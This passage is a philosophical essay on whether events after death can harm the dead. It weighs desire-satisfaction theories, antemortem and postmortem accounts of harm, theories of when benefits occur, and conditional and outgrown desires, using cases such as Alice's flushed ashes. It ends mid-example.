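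This reply is weaker than it looks. The passenger never learns of the recovery, so it can't change his experiences, but Lukas himself denies that this settles whether it benefits him. The passenger only hoped in the first story but achieved something in the second. People who care about achievement will find that difference enough, although his success in the chicken-bone version depends heavily on luck.

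An achievement account applies more readily to some of the dead than to others. Clyfford Still's museum completed a project he had worked on himself. Alice told her husband what she wanted and trusted him to do it, which may be too little to make the scattering one of her achievements, though she did arrange it rather than merely hope for it. The account also leaves out the fan, who wants the team to win but plays no part in the winning.

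### Knowing that a wish has come true

Heathwood (2006), in *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism*, suggested instead that the passenger in the stranger case doesn't benefit from the recovery because the passenger doesn't know about it. On his theory, you benefit when you want something and believe at the same time that you have it. So it was good for Alice to believe that Ted would scatter her ashes, and nothing Ted did after her death could change that. Heathwood adds that we may still have a duty to carry out the wishes of the dead, but it would have to be based on something other than their welfare.

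The obvious objection to Heathwood's view is that it makes the deceived businessman's life as good for him as a life without the deception, since he believes that his family loves him. Heathwood accepts this implication and suggests that we look down on the deceived life because it lacks other things, such as dignity or achievement. For readers who disagree, he describes a revised version of the view in which the belief counts for more if it is true.

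*Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism* goes further by arguing that you benefit from something only while you want it, it is the case, and you are consciously aware of both facts. Its main argument compares the stranger case with that of a writer under a repressive regime whose greatest wish is to publish his manuscript. A friend smuggles it abroad, where it is a great success, but the writer never finds out. His desire is about his own life, so Parfit's restriction would count it. If we nevertheless think he gains nothing, ignorance explains why neither he nor the passenger benefits. But anyone who thinks Clyfford Still gained from his museum will probably think the writer gained too, and will look for another explanation of the stranger case.

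A second argument concerns someone who has excellent but misleading evidence that none of their desires is satisfied, when all of them are. This person is miserable every day, so it is hard to believe their life is going perfectly. A desire theorist can reply that nobody so miserable has all their desires satisfied, since they surely want not to be miserable.

Requiring both truth and awareness is quite attractive because it can explain the businessman's case without implying anything about Alice's. In an honest version of his life he would have been loved and would have known it, so the deceit deprived him of that benefit. But if Ted had climbed the mountain, Alice would have been no more aware of it than she was of the flushing.

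But *Hidden Desires* (Yu 2022) describes two men who pose a problem for the awareness view. Both want love and respect, and neither knows whether he has it, though only the first man does. His life seems better for him, but on the awareness view neither man benefits, because neither is aware of having what he wants. The objection is serious because it concerns living people and doesn't depend on remote desires.

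### Accepting that the stranger's cure is good for you

The remaining option is to count every desire as relevant to a person's life and explain why the stranger's recovery only seems to do the passenger no good. Lukas thinks we mistake a tiny benefit for none. Most of our desires, including the strongest, are about our own bodies, families and work. The passenger's mild wish about a stranger counts for almost nothing beside them, but he still benefits slightly when it comes true.

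Yu agrees but thinks this isn't enough. Suppose someone is always meeting strangers, forms a strong wish about each of their lives, and never hears of them again. If all the wishes come true, Lukas has to say that this person benefits a great deal, which is no easier to believe than the original result. Yu therefore adds a desire that the story leaves out: people who want something usually also want to know whether it has happened. If the stranger's recovery is worth 5 to the passenger and not knowing about it takes away 3, the passenger gains only 2, and we can easily overlook such a small gain.

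Two objections seem to limit this defence. First, as Yu concedes, a person may want future generations to flourish far more than they want to know whether this happens, and then the benefit remains large. Second, *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism* compares two copies of one person, one in a world where the number of atoms is prime and one in a world where it isn't. Neither copy knows the number, so both have the same frustrated wish to know, and Yu still has to say that one is better off.

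If the stranger had died, the passenger would have had a frustrated wish worth −5 and would still have lost 3 by not knowing, for a total of −8 instead of 2. The recovery therefore makes a difference of 10 to him, just as it would if he had never wanted to know. The hidden desire lowers his well-being but doesn't change how much the recovery matters to him. For the same reason, the harm that Ted did to Alice is still 16.

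### Five wishes

The table applies each view to five wishes, assuming the person never learns whether the wish came true. "Yes" means that, on that view, the person benefits if the wish comes true.

| Which desires count | The stranger's cure | Alice's ashes | A good name after death | People flourishing centuries hence | A prime number of atoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
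| All of them, with a hidden desire to know | Yes, partly offset | Yes, partly offset | Yes, partly offset | Yes, partly offset | Yes, partly offset |
| Those about one's own life | No | Probably | Probably | No | No |
| Those for things that require one's existence | No | No | No | No | No |
| Those for things that genuinely attract one | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if the idea appeals |
| Aims one has acted on | No | Unclear | If one worked for it | If one worked for it | No |
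| Those one believes or knows to be satisfied | No | No | No | No | No |

Two of the restrictions exclude all five wishes, and in both cases the exclusion of posthumous harm is deliberate. Overvold wanted this result, and *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism* counts it as a key advantage of requiring a desire and its object to exist together. Lukas counts the same result against that requirement, because he thinks it is good for parents if their children flourish after the parents die. Both sides use a judgment about the dead as evidence for or against a theory of well-being, so neither can cite the theory as independent support for that judgment. The two questions therefore have to be settled together.

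Cases about the living give some independent help in choosing a restriction. Overvold's test gives a poor result for the mother of the sick child, and Parfit's has much the same problem. An awareness requirement works for the mother and the fan, who both find out what happened, but fails for the two men who don't know whether anyone loves them. An account based on aims can explain those men and the mother, since love and a child's health are things that people work for, but it leaves out the fan. These two restrictions seem to handle the living best, but they give different results for the dead. Under the awareness requirement, nothing that happened after their deaths was good or bad for either Still or Alice. Under the account based on aims, Still benefited from his museum, and Alice's case depends on whether asking Ted was enough to make the mountain one of her aims.

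## Who is harmed, and when, if the person is dead?

Even if Alice's wish about the mountain is one of the desires that count, Ted can appeal to the existence requirement, the principle that nothing can be intrinsically bad for a person at a time when that person doesn't exist. This raises the problem of the missing subject, which goes back to Epicurus's writing on death.

The requirement covers only what is bad in itself. Heathwood imagines a company that dumps toxic waste near the home where Jules will be born two years later. If the waste makes Jules ill, the dumping harmed him even though he didn't exist when it happened, because he exists when he is ill. In Alice's case, the frustration of her wish would be bad in itself, and it is hard to say when she suffered that.

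The result is a dilemma:

1. If Ted's act harmed Alice, it harmed her either after her death or before it.
2. It didn't harm her after her death, because she no longer existed.
3. It didn't harm her before her death, because Ted hadn't done it yet, and causes don't work backwards.
4. So Ted's act didn't harm Alice.

A case of Jeff McMahan's gives some reason to think that one of these steps is wrong. A man is on holiday on a remote island when his life's work collapses at home on Friday. On Sunday, before the news reaches the island, a shark kills him. Frugé's *Value After Death* (2022) quotes McMahan's comment that the size of the man's misfortune hardly seems to depend on whether the collapse comes shortly before or shortly after he dies. Anyone who accepts both unfelt harm and the dilemma has to say that a collapse on Saturday would be a disaster for him but a collapse on Monday would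 not harm him at all.

### Harm while the person was alive

Pitcher, and later Feinberg, denied step 3. On their antemortem view, Ted's victim is what Pitcher called the "ante-mortem person", the living Alice who wanted her ashes on the mountain. The view respects the existence requirement, since Pitcher and Feinberg never claimed that people can suffer harm while they are dead. Scarre (2013), in *The Vulnerability of the Dead*, thinks critics often overlook this.

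*George Pitcher on the Misfortunes of the Dead* (Hauskeller, 2017) retells Pitcher's main example, which concerns the philosopher Bishop Berkeley, whose son William died at 14. Pitcher supposes that William had a genetic condition that made an early death inevitable. It was a misfortune for Berkeley that his son was going to die young, whether or not Berkeley knew it. If Berkeley had died first, it would still have been true throughout his last years that William was going to die young, so Pitcher concludes that Berkeley would still have suffered the misfortune.

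This example is easier to accept than Alice's, because William's condition already existed while his father was alive. Perhaps the illness was bad for Berkeley, and the later death did him no further harm. Nothing in Alice's lifetime made it inevitable that Ted would flush the ashes, so her case needs a general explanation of how an event can matter to a time before it happened.

Heathwood explains this with the example of a cigarette. Mia smokes one today and announces that it is her last. Five years later she smokes another, so today's cigarette was not her last. Because "last" is partly a claim about the future, the later cigarette could make her description of the earlier one false without changing the earlier cigarette or her lungs on the day she smoked it. Philosophers call this relation truth-making, and nobody thinks it requires backward causation.

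The same reasoning applies to Alice:

1. While she is alive, Alice wants Ted to scatter her ashes on the mountain after she dies.
2. Whether this desire is satisfied or frustrated depends on what Ted does later.
3. Ted flushes the ashes. The desire that Alice had while she was alive was therefore a frustrated desire.
4. If a person has a frustrated desire at some time, that is bad for the person at that time.
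5. So it was bad for Alice, while she was alive, that she had this desire.

Steps 1 to 3 describe Alice's desire the same way we described Mia's cigarette, and none of them requires that Ted's act changed anything in her mind or body. Pitcher and Feinberg add that it was true all along that her wish would fail, although nobody could have known it. In 1984, Pitcher compared this to the claim that if the world blew up during the presidency after Ronald Reagan's, Reagan would already have been the penultimate president while he was in office.

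Pitcher thought that people suspect backward causation because they picture harm as "a kind of alteration in one's metaphysical state" (quoted in Franchitti, *I Owe It to Her*). When a child dies far away, something bad happens to the parent at once, before any news arrives. We don't conclude that the death acted instantly across the distance, and Pitcher saw no more reason to think that Ted's act affected the past. Walter Glannon disagrees because, much like Belshaw, he ties harm to changes within the person. But on that account the distant death doesn't harm the parent until the news arrives either, so Glannon is objecting to unfelt harm in general.

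### Objections to the antemortem view

James Stacey Taylor, who doubts that posthumous harm is possible, accepts that later events can make earlier descriptions true, but he replies that defenders of the antemortem view still have to show that harming can work in the same unproblematic way. Heathwood answers that everyone should grant steps 1 to 3, and that step 4 is a principle about well-being that adds no further connection between the two times.

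This seems to answer the charge of backward causation, but it won't persuade Taylor that Ted harmed Alice, because he can reject step 4. Ott (2012) makes this sort of objection in *Are There Duties To The Dead*, published in Philosophy Now, and it doesn't depend on whether causes can work backwards. Pitcher defined a harm as something contrary to one of a person's important desires or interests, and Ott calls this definition "false and useless". Ott's example is Mrs White, whose business, the chief interest of her life, fails after her death. If we think nothing bad happened to Mrs White, we should deny that frustrated desires are always bad for the people who have them.

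Joan Callahan objected that if Alice was harmed while she was alive, Ted must have been to blame then, before he had done anything wrong. Raymond Belliotti replied that we can blame people only after they act, even if the harm comes earlier. This seems right, since blame and harm come at different times in the toxic waste case, where the company does wrong two years before Jules is born. Ted's choice also determined whether Alice was harmed. If he had changed his mind and driven to the mountain, it would have been true all along that her wish would come true.

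Hauskeller doubts that anything can be true all along. He argues that if it were already true that Reagan was the penultimate president, there could not be two more presidents after him, and the future would be fixed. But a claim about the future can be true without being necessary. It may have been true that Ted would flush the ashes even though he could have done otherwise. Heathwood adds that people who think claims about an open future are not yet true or false can say that Alice's desire gained the property of being frustrated only when Ted acted. He allows that this version may have serious problems, but it doesn't involve backward causation either.

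Hauskeller also objects that on Pitcher's view a life is never complete. He imagines a philosopher who cares greatly about lasting fame. Someone destroys his masterpiece after his death, a secret copy turns up 200 years later and makes him famous, and a thousand years on everyone has forgotten him. His life seems to go from good to bad, back to good and then to bad again. But if the facts about his fame were true all along, only other people's knowledge of his life changes. This reply implies that the philosopher could never know how well his own life was going. Anyone who thinks that deceit harmed Kagan's businessman already accepts that a person can be wrong about how well his life is going.

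A defender of the antemortem view also has to say when in her life Alice was harmed. Feinberg answered that the harm begins when a person acquires the interest that later events will thwart. Luper (2007), in *Mortal Harm*, says that the timing depends on what interests people have. If it is always in our interest that our lives go as well as possible, Ted's act was bad for Alice even when she was a child who had never seen the mountain. If only particular interests matter, it was bad for her only while she had the wish.

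Luper tries to show that harms from events after death are less mysterious than they sound. He imagines a colleague who visits him on his deathbed, tells him she has stolen his book manuscript, and promises to destroy it a week after he dies. He takes this as a blow to his present interests. His dismay is weak evidence by itself, because people also dread next week's surgery, and the pain of surgery is bad for them only when they feel it. But Luper will be dead when the manuscript is destroyed. If the loss is bad for him at all, and things can be bad for a person only while that person exists (the existence requirement), it must be bad for him while he is alive.

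The hardest cases for the antemortem view involve people who live to see the event. Waluchow (1986), in *Feinberg's Theory of “Preposthumous” Harm*, finds it difficult to see why harm should come before the event that gives rise to it only when the victim is dead. Luper accepts that it can come first in other cases too. In one of his examples, a driver called Spiteman will take revenge on Luper next month by turning his fiancée against him. She will marry Luper anyway and hide her loathing. Luper thinks this is already bad for him, though she still loves him today. Most people would probably say the misfortune begins when she stops loving him. The antemortem view can be consistent here only by dating some harms to living people surprisingly early.

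### Something that survives the person

Other defenders keep the more natural idea that when an event after death causes harm, the harm also occurs after death. On one version of this postmortem view, the harm falls on something that still exists then. In a 1977 paper, Feinberg proposed that a person's interests could fill this role, so Alice's interest in the mountain could outlast her and be the true subject of the harm. He gave this up in *Harm to Others* because it treated each interest as if it "were a little person in its own right".

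Daniel Sperling proposes a "Human Subject" that always exists, but logically rather than materially. Frugé once suggested that people are concrete while they are alive and exist forever afterwards as abstract objects. Belliotti thinks that a person's life, in the sense of a biography, can continue after death, so the flushing of Alice's ashes is part of her life story. But he denies that making the story worse harms Alice, since she no longer exists.

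Belliotti's caution seems to apply to the other proposals as well. Heathwood asks whether a person literally becomes the surviving thing and, if not, how harming that thing could harm the person. If Alice does become an abstract object, it is unclear how an object that isn't conscious could fare badly. The existence requirement is plausible because whatever suffers a harm must be capable of faring well or badly, and the existence of an abstract Alice doesn't show that she has this capacity. Frugé raised similar questions about his own proposal and now prefers a different view.

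### Harm with nobody there

Frugé and Harriet Baber now deny step 2. They accept that Alice doesn't exist after her death but hold that things can still be bad for her then. Frugé replaces the existence requirement with a weaker condition, that people can have well-being at a time only if they were alive at some earlier time. Alice meets this condition, but a rock doesn't.

Frugé's main argument comes from a version of the island story in which the collapse is slow. Aggie, who has spent their life developing farming technology, is on the island while the business loses its funding on Friday and its building contracts over the weekend. On Sunday a shark kills Aggie, and on Monday regulators ban one product after another until nothing is left. Aggie never learns any of this. Frugé finds it arbitrary to say that the collapse harms Aggie from Friday to Sunday and then stops doing so, or that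 Monday's events harm Aggie only at earlier times. He thinks the straightforward view is that the harm lasts as long as the collapse.

This is a problem for anyone who dates Friday's harm to Friday and Monday's harm to some earlier time. Someone who accepts steps 4 and 5 treats the two days alike, because each event frustrates a desire Aggie already had, and each harm occurs while Aggie has that desire. Their view therefore implies no sudden break on Sunday. But it has the odd result that Friday's losses were bad for Aggie on Thursday, which is the same problem that the Spiteman case raised.

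Frugé also argues that death could not be a lasting misfortune unless people kept their well-being after they died. In his example, Dethora dies at 80 after a life worth 90 units, which would have been worth 130 if she had lived another 20 years. If nobody has any well-being after death, then once those 20 years have passed, both the actual life and the longer one are worth nothing to her, and her death is no longer bad for her. He compares the two lives to two cups of water after the water has evaporated. Rainfall may be a better comparison. One year can have been wetter than another even after the water is gone, and Dethora's actual life can have contained less good than the longer one would have, even though nobody still has that good.

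Frugé suggests that well-being could outlast a person because it may be something people make, like a piece of music. In one example, a composer writes a rule that turns 500 years of city temperatures into notes, then dies, and the piece continues to grow. This shows that something a person began can go on changing after their death, but not that the changes make the composer better or worse off when they occur. Frugé grants that such cases are not decisive.

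Luper objects that a creature can be harmed at a time only if its well-being could rise or fall at that time. Having no friends isn't bad for a shoe, because a shoe has no well-being that could change. He argues that the well-being of the dead can't change either, although they can still acquire new properties, as Socrates does each year when another philosophy class studies him. Frugé could answer that his weaker condition also excludes the shoe, since it was never alive. The two conditions differ only over beings that once had a welfare, so comparisons with shoes can't show which condition is right.

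Subsequentism, an account of when death itself is bad, holds that dying makes people worse off during the period when they would otherwise have been living well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses this view, and Ben Bradley, who defends it, gives the dead a well-being level of zero. Alice would have been dead when Ted acted whatever he did, and her level would be zero whether her ashes were on the mountain or in the sewer, so the comparison shows no harm to her.

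### Harm at no time

Nagel suggested a way to avoid the dilemma. Writing about death, he said that a person has a definite place in time, but that the good and bad things that happen to them may not. If this applies to Alice, step 1 is false. Ted's act happened on a particular day and was bad for her, but there was no time at which it was bad for her.

"When was it bad for Alice?" can also mean either "When is it true that it was bad for her?" or "When was she badly off because of it?" Luper illustrates the difference with a stubbed toe. It is always true that stubbing the toe was bad for him, but he was badly off because of it only while it hurt. Feldman's claim that a person's death is bad for them "eternally" answers the first question, but his critics were asking the second.

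An atemporal answer is attractive for death, because comparing Hilda's lifetime total with the one she would have had if she had lived longer doesn't require a date. But Alice's lifetime total is lower only if it includes something bad in itself, a frustrated desire. So an atemporalist has to explain how a bad thing can count toward her life without occurring in it. Choo (2025), in *Desire Satisfaction and Temporal Well-Being*, concludes that harm after death is harder to place in time than the harm of dying.

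Heathwood considers three versions of atemporalism. If no harms have dates, then even the harm of a headache has no date, which is absurd. If only harms that are neither felt nor based on desire lack dates, then ridicule behind a living man's back harms him at no time, though it seems to harm him while it is going on. If such harms lack dates only when the victim is dead, the view is coherent but looks invented to solve this problem. William Grey suggests that the harm has blurred edges, like the onset of baldness, but Luper points out that a blurred period must still fall before, during or after death.

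### When a satisfied desire does a person good

The disagreement between the antemortem and postmortem views is part of a wider question for desire theorists. People often want things at one time that happen at another, and if fulfilling such a desire benefits them, desire theorists must explain when it does so. The same question arises for the harm of a frustrated desire, where the "time of the object" is when the thing wanted would have had to happen.

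Alice's desire came before its object, but the order can be reversed. Heathwood describes Fabienne, who has recently become a fan of the Los Angeles Dodgers. She learns that they played in baseball's World Series in 2018 and wants them to have won it. They lost. The views give these results:

| When benefit or harm occurs | Alice and the ashes | Fabienne and the 2018 team |
|---|---|---|
| At the time of the desire | Harm while she was alive | Harm now |
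| At the time of the object | Harm after her death | Harm in 2018 |
| At the two times fused into one | Harm over the fused period, but not during either part | The same |
| At whichever time is later | Harm after her death | Harm now |
| At the time of the desire, but never for desires about the future | No harm | Harm now |
| Only if desire and object coincide (concurrentism) | No harm | No harm |

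Fabienne's case counts heavily against the view that a benefit or harm occurs at the time of the desire's object. She had no interest in the Dodgers in 2018, so their defeat can hardly have been bad for her then. The time of the desire is a far more natural answer in her case. The time-of-object view also implies that people can gain or lose before they are born, if they later want something about that period. Baber nevertheless accepts the time-of-object view.

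Duncan Purves defends the fused time by comparing it to a class that meets on Mondays and Fridays. The class takes place over both days together, and a benefit might likewise belong to the desire and its object together. Choo replies that people who enjoyed only the first half of a football match didn't enjoy themselves over the two halves combined. Similarly, Alice wanted something during only one part of the fused period. That period also includes a time when she didn't exist, so the proposal is hard to reconcile with the existence requirement.

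Lin has proposed asymmetrism, the view that the benefit or harm occurs at the later of the two times. This gives the natural answer for Fabienne but places the harm to Alice after her death. Lin also offers a version that respects the existence requirement, which implies that Ted did not harm Alice. *Asymmetrism and the Magnitudes of Welfare Benefits* argues that the view also gives implausible answers about how much a satisfied desire benefits someone.

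Concurrentism avoids these choices by denying any benefit or harm when a desire and its object don't overlap in time. (In writing about death, "concurrentism" often means the view that death harms us at the moment we die.) Choo tests it with the example of Helen, who sang karaoke at university without caring how well she sang. At 50 she takes up singing seriously and wants to have sung well back then. Choo thinks that if she did, it is good for her now, which concurrentism rules out.

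Another argument against concurrentism compares distance in time with distance in space. If Choo is in Singapore and wants his wife, an astronaut on the moon, to be faithful, her infidelity is bad for him even though it happens 240,000 miles away. Since distance in space doesn't matter, the argument goes, distance in time shouldn't either. Bradley answers that we speak of how well off people are at a time, but never at a place. Choo replies that this concerns when people benefit and leaves open whether they can benefit from something far away in time. The analogy has some force, though it can't show that the two kinds of distance are alike in every way.

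### Whether Alice's wish failed while she was alive

Choo's own view, the fifth in the table, treats the past and the future differently. He builds it on two principles:

- People benefit from something at a time only if they want it at that time. The thought is that what is good for people must appeal to them, so it can't benefit them at a time when they don't care about it.
- People don't receive a benefit until every condition for receiving it has been met. If a university will approve your tenure next month, you don't have tenure today.

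For Fabienne and Helen, both principles allow a benefit or harm now, because the past event is over and they have the desire. For Alice, they leave no time when she could be harmed, because the first excludes every moment after her death, when she wanted nothing, and the second excludes every moment before Ted acted. Choo argues that the harm can't be timeless either, and concludes that desire theorists should deny that events after death can be good or bad for the person who died. He adds that our reasons to honour a dead person's wishes must then come from something other than that person's well-being.

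Choo's argument is probably the strongest recent case against the antemortem view, because he doesn't accuse anyone of believing in backward causation. He accepts that a later event can make an earlier description true, but denies that this is enough for a desire to be satisfied at the earlier time.

Donald Bruckner argues that a person benefits when she has the desire, even if what she wants happens later. If Eve wants in 2025 to be pregnant in 2026, and she will be, Bruckner says the conditions for her benefit are already met in 2025, because it is already true that she will be pregnant. Choo replies that if the pregnancy can be in the future, the desire should be able to be in the future too. Eve's desire would then have been satisfied in 1999, long before she had it. Choo challenges opponents to explain why the desire and the pregnancy should be treated differently.

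Choo's first principle seems to supply the explanation. It requires Eve to care about the pregnancy at the time she benefits, because something she didn't care about wouldn't be good for her. That reason doesn't require the pregnancy to have happened by then, and Choo himself insists that people can care now about things that haven't happened yet. So a defender of the antemortem view can reject Choo's second principle, requiring that the desire be present when the person benefits but not that its object be present then.

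The remaining dispute is whether having a frustrated desire is more like having tenure or like smoking one's last cigarette. People have tenure only from the day the university grants it, but Mia's last cigarette is her last while she is smoking it, even though this can be confirmed only years later. The way people ordinarily talk about benefits supports the comparison with tenure. Luper, who defends the antemortem view, admits that people typically don't think they have got what they want until it happens. Harms are less clear, because we can sensibly say that someone's work today is in vain if the project will come to nothing. Scarre makes a similar point about King Priam of Troy, imagining that he had died content while the Greek fleet was still at sea. Everything he had built was about to fall, so it seems wrong to say that all was well with him.

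This comparison fits Priam better than Alice, since his labours can be in vain while she only had a wish. But if frustrated desires are bad in themselves, dating the harm to the time of the desire explains who was harmed and when in Alice's case, and it handles Fabienne's case well. Its main weakness is that it seems to count desires people later gave up. In Choo's example, Gary longs to live in Japan at 21, loses all interest by his late twenties, and is posted there at 30. If people benefit at the time of the desire, the posting was good for Gary at 21, though he had stopped wanting it years before it came.

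## Do wishes count after the person stops having them?

Richard Brandt imagined that his six-year-old son had decided to celebrate turning fifty by riding a roller coaster. Brandt thought that parents planning for the boy's lifetime well-being would hardly need to consider this wish, and added that we ignore our own past desires too. If the son no longer cares for roller coasters at fifty and spends his birthday at home, it is hard to believe that this harms him at all. The simplest explanation is that a wish stops counting once the person no longer has it.

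Brandt's example threatens every account of posthumous harm that relies on frustrated desires, though he wasn't writing about the dead. As Heathwood points out, if you have a desire about what happens after your death, you will no longer have it when the time comes. When Ted flushed the ashes, Alice no longer wanted to be on the mountain, just as the fifty-year-old no longer wants to be on the roller coaster. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a related "immunity argument", that death makes people immune to further harm.

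The problem remains even if the harm occurs at the time of the desire, because the boy's wish would still count, just as Gary's abandoned wish to live in Japan did. Anyone who wants to count Alice's wish but not the boy's has to find some other difference between them.

### What a wish can depend on

Perhaps the boy's wish was conditional and Alice's was not. But philosophers use "conditional" in at least three senses, and a desire can be conditional in one sense but not in the others.

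Some wishes depend on an outside fact. In Heathwood's example, you want to go for a walk later, but only if it isn't raining.

Sometimes a person wants something only if they will still want it when the time comes. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) describes wanting to swim when the moon rises, but only if he still wants to by then. He thinks many wishes are like this because we expect to enjoy getting what we want, and we won't enjoy it if we have stopped wanting it. But he also imagines a woman on a train telling him her life's ambitions, which gives him a strong wish that she succeed. He knows the wish won't last, yet he wants her to succeed whether or not he still cares. His clearest examples of wishes without this condition are about what happens after death. People who believe that death is the end can't make these wishes conditional on still having them, because they believe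 that the condition could never be met.

A wish can also depend on being alive. In "The Makropulos Case" (1973), Bernard Williams imagined someone deciding whether to go on living. A desire for food can't settle the question if the person wants food only on the assumption of being alive. A desire that does settle it in favour of living, such as a desire to finish a book, can't rest on that assumption. Williams called such desires categorical. He used them to argue, against Epicurus, that death can be an evil, because someone with a categorical desire has a reason to avoid whatever would prevent its satisfaction, and death often would.

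Williams's title refers to Elina Makropulos, a character in a play by Karel Čapek. An elixir has kept her at age 42 for three hundred years, and she has become bored, cold and indifferent to everything. She refuses to take the elixir again and dies. Williams thought that anyone who lived long enough would run out of categorical desires, so living forever would be intolerable, although death can still come too early.

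Alice wants her ashes scattered only once she has died. Her wish doesn't depend on her being alive or still wanting it at the time, but it gives her no reason to go on living, because it can't come true until she is dead. Clyfford Still, by contrast, could have wanted to live longer to work towards the museum he wished for. So a wish about events after death need not be the kind of desire that Williams thought could give a person a reason to go on living.

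Conversely, a wish can be conditional on the person being alive but not on their still having the wish. Someone may want a warm house in old age, even if by then they are too confused to care about it. If they die at fifty, not having a warm house at seventy doesn't seem to frustrate that wish.

### When a condition fails

Kris McDaniel and Ben Bradley have proposed a rule for such cases. As Chappell (2008), in *Desires with Presuppositions*, explains, they think that every desire relates a person to an object, P, and a condition, Q. For an ordinary unconditional desire, Q is something trivially true. The rule has three parts:

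- The desire is satisfied if Q and P are both true.
- The desire is frustrated if Q is true and P is false.
- The desire is cancelled if Q is false, whether or not P is true.

McDaniel and Bradley compare cancelled desires to conditional bets. Suppose you bet on a horse on the condition that it rains. If it stays dry, the bet is cancelled, and you neither win nor lose.

In *Desire and Satisfaction*, Shaw (2019) uses the example of Tom, who wants to eat but then loses his appetite. If Tom eats anyway to avoid offending his host, he doesn't seem to have satisfied his earlier desire. If he goes to bed without eating, he doesn't seem to have frustrated it either. A theory on which desires can only be satisfied or frustrated has to count his desire as one or the other.

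The rule gives the following results for some sample wishes:

| Wish | Condition | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A child wants Santa to have a nice Christmas | Santa exists | There is no Santa | Cancelled |
| Someone wants ice cream later | They still feel like it | The craving passes | Cancelled |
| Someone wants to go for a walk later | It isn't raining | It stays dry, but they have to work | Frustrated |
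| Someone wants tea with sugar | None | There is tea but no sugar | Frustrated |
| Someone wants a warm house in old age | They are alive then | They die at fifty | Cancelled |
| Alice wants her ashes on the mountain | She has died | Ted flushes them | Frustrated |

Chappell warns against treating too many desires as conditional. A student suggested that a person might want tea on the condition that there is sugar, but Chappell thinks it more plausible that the person simply wants both. He also disagrees with McDaniel and Bradley's claim that wanting Bob to be happy is conditional on Bob's happiness not causing a billion deaths. He thinks you would still want Bob to be happy, but your much stronger desire to prevent the deaths would outweigh that desire.

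Chappell's test for a cancelled desire is whether missing out is in any way bad from the point of view of the person who has it. That works well for tea but is less useful for Brandt's boy. We wanted to know whether the boy's wish was conditional to explain why staying at home doesn't harm him. If we have to decide first whether staying at home is bad for him, the test can't provide the explanation.

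Shaw doubts that we need a category of cancelled desires. A desire can be called satisfied because what the person wanted is the case, or because the desire has ended in the normal way, as hunger does when we eat. When Tom eats out of politeness, he satisfies his earlier desire only in the first sense, because he had already lost it. Shaw argues that distinguishing the two senses removes the contradiction.

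This may be the better account of how we talk about appetites, but it doesn't tell us whether Tom benefits from eating a meal he no longer wants. Anyone who denies that he benefits still needs a reason to disregard his earlier desire, and its cancellation is one. Alice's wish had ended before anyone could fulfil it, so it could be satisfied only in the sense that what she wished for came true.

Brandt's boy may have wanted the ride only on condition that he still wanted it at fifty. If so, losing interest cancelled his wish. Alice's wish had no such condition, so Ted frustrated it. According to Asker, Boonin's defence of posthumous harm begins with this distinction between conditional and unconditional wishes.

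But a six-year-old has probably never asked himself whether his wish has such a condition. In *Theorizing about Desire* (2008), Chappell discusses Liz Harman's suggestion that a child who wants to be a fireman has an unconditional desire that he hasn't thought through. Chappell prefers to treat the desire as conditional, because this neatly explains why the child loses nothing by growing up to want something else. That explanation is a reason to want the desire to be conditional, but not evidence about what the child had in mind.

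Heathwood removes the doubt by supposing that the boy, when asked whether he would like the ride even if he no longer wanted it at fifty, emphatically said yes. His wish is then as unconditional as Alice's in the relevant respect. Staying at home still seems to do him no harm, so cancellation can't be the whole solution.

### Unconditional wishes that people outgrow

Between the ages of 7 and 24, Parfit wanted above all to be a poet. He knew that other careers might tempt him, and he wanted to be a poet even if he later wanted something else. He became a philosopher instead. If unconditional desires like this one still count after we lose them, he had a strong reason to write poems in middle age, though he no longer wanted to. He thought most of us would find this hard to believe.

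Parfit's other example concerns how long a desire lasts. He imagines that for fifty years his two strongest desires are that Venice be saved and that he be one of its saviours, so he makes regular payments to a preservation fund. Then a new passion takes over and he stops caring about the city for good. If strong desires count for more the longer they last, and it makes no difference when a person has them, his fifty-year desires may outweigh everything he will want in the few years he has left. It would then be against his interests to stop paying, even though he no longer cares about Venice.

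Parfit also considers a version in which he works for fifty years to save Venice and dies still caring about it, and then a flood destroys the city. On the Success Theory, which counts only desires about one's own life, the flood means that his life's work was in vain and his life went less well than people had believed. Parfit thinks both this claim and its denial are defensible.

He suggested treating the two versions differently. People who lose a desire because they have changed their minds about what is worth wanting can reasonably ignore it, since it depended on a judgement they now reject. Death ends a person's desires without this change of mind, so we shouldn't ignore the desires that someone had when dying.

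Parfit thought this reply was incomplete. He had stopped wanting to write poetry without deciding that it was less worthwhile than he had believed. The reply doesn't explain why he could ignore his earlier desire, and it wouldn't cover the boy if he merely lost his taste for roller coasters. Parfit also made an exception for changes of mind that we regard as a corruption, as when someone abandons their ideals.

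The immunity argument relies on Parfit's idea that we have no reason to fulfil past desires. Luper, in *Past Desires and the Dead* (2005), argues that this idea doesn't commit Parfit to indifference about events after death, because the inference from the idea to that indifference equivocates. It could do so because we can say that both the fifty-year-old and Alice "no longer care" about what they once wanted, even though he has turned his attention to other things and she has died.

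Bruckner, in *Present desire satisfaction and past well-being*, takes the opposite view, that past desires count even when the person has given them up. This would make it easy to defend the claim that Alice is harmed. But since Bruckner places the benefit at the time of the desire, the view also implies that riding the roller coaster at fifty would be good for the son at six.

### Changing one's mind and dying

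Boonin accepts something like that implication and tries to make it easier to believe. Asker explains Boonin's approach with the example of Chris, who wanted for years to hear rock music on his fiftieth birthday. A week beforehand his tastes begin to change. By the day itself he wants easy listening, and his friends play it. If his old desire was conditional on his still having it, it stopped counting when he lost it. If it wasn't, Boonin says the friends harmed him in one sense and benefited him in another.

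An event harms someone in the whole-life sense if it reduces how far the desires they have over their whole life are satisfied. It harms them in the remaining-life sense if it does this for the desires they have from some point onwards, here the birthday. Playing easy listening harms Chris in the whole-life sense, because it frustrates his old desire, but benefits him in the remaining-life sense. Boonin thinks the claim that Chris was harmed sounds absurd because we are thinking about the rest of his life. Events after death can harm people only in the whole-life sense, but Boonin thinks this is enough for posthumous harm.

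Asker shows that this doesn't help with a slightly different case. Andy wants his family to recite Maya Angelou's poem "Still I Rise" at his eightieth birthday party. After careful thought, he decides he wants her poem "On Aging" instead. Neither desire is conditional on its own persistence. A few days before the party, a stroke leaves him unable to have desires about poetry. His family recites "On Aging".

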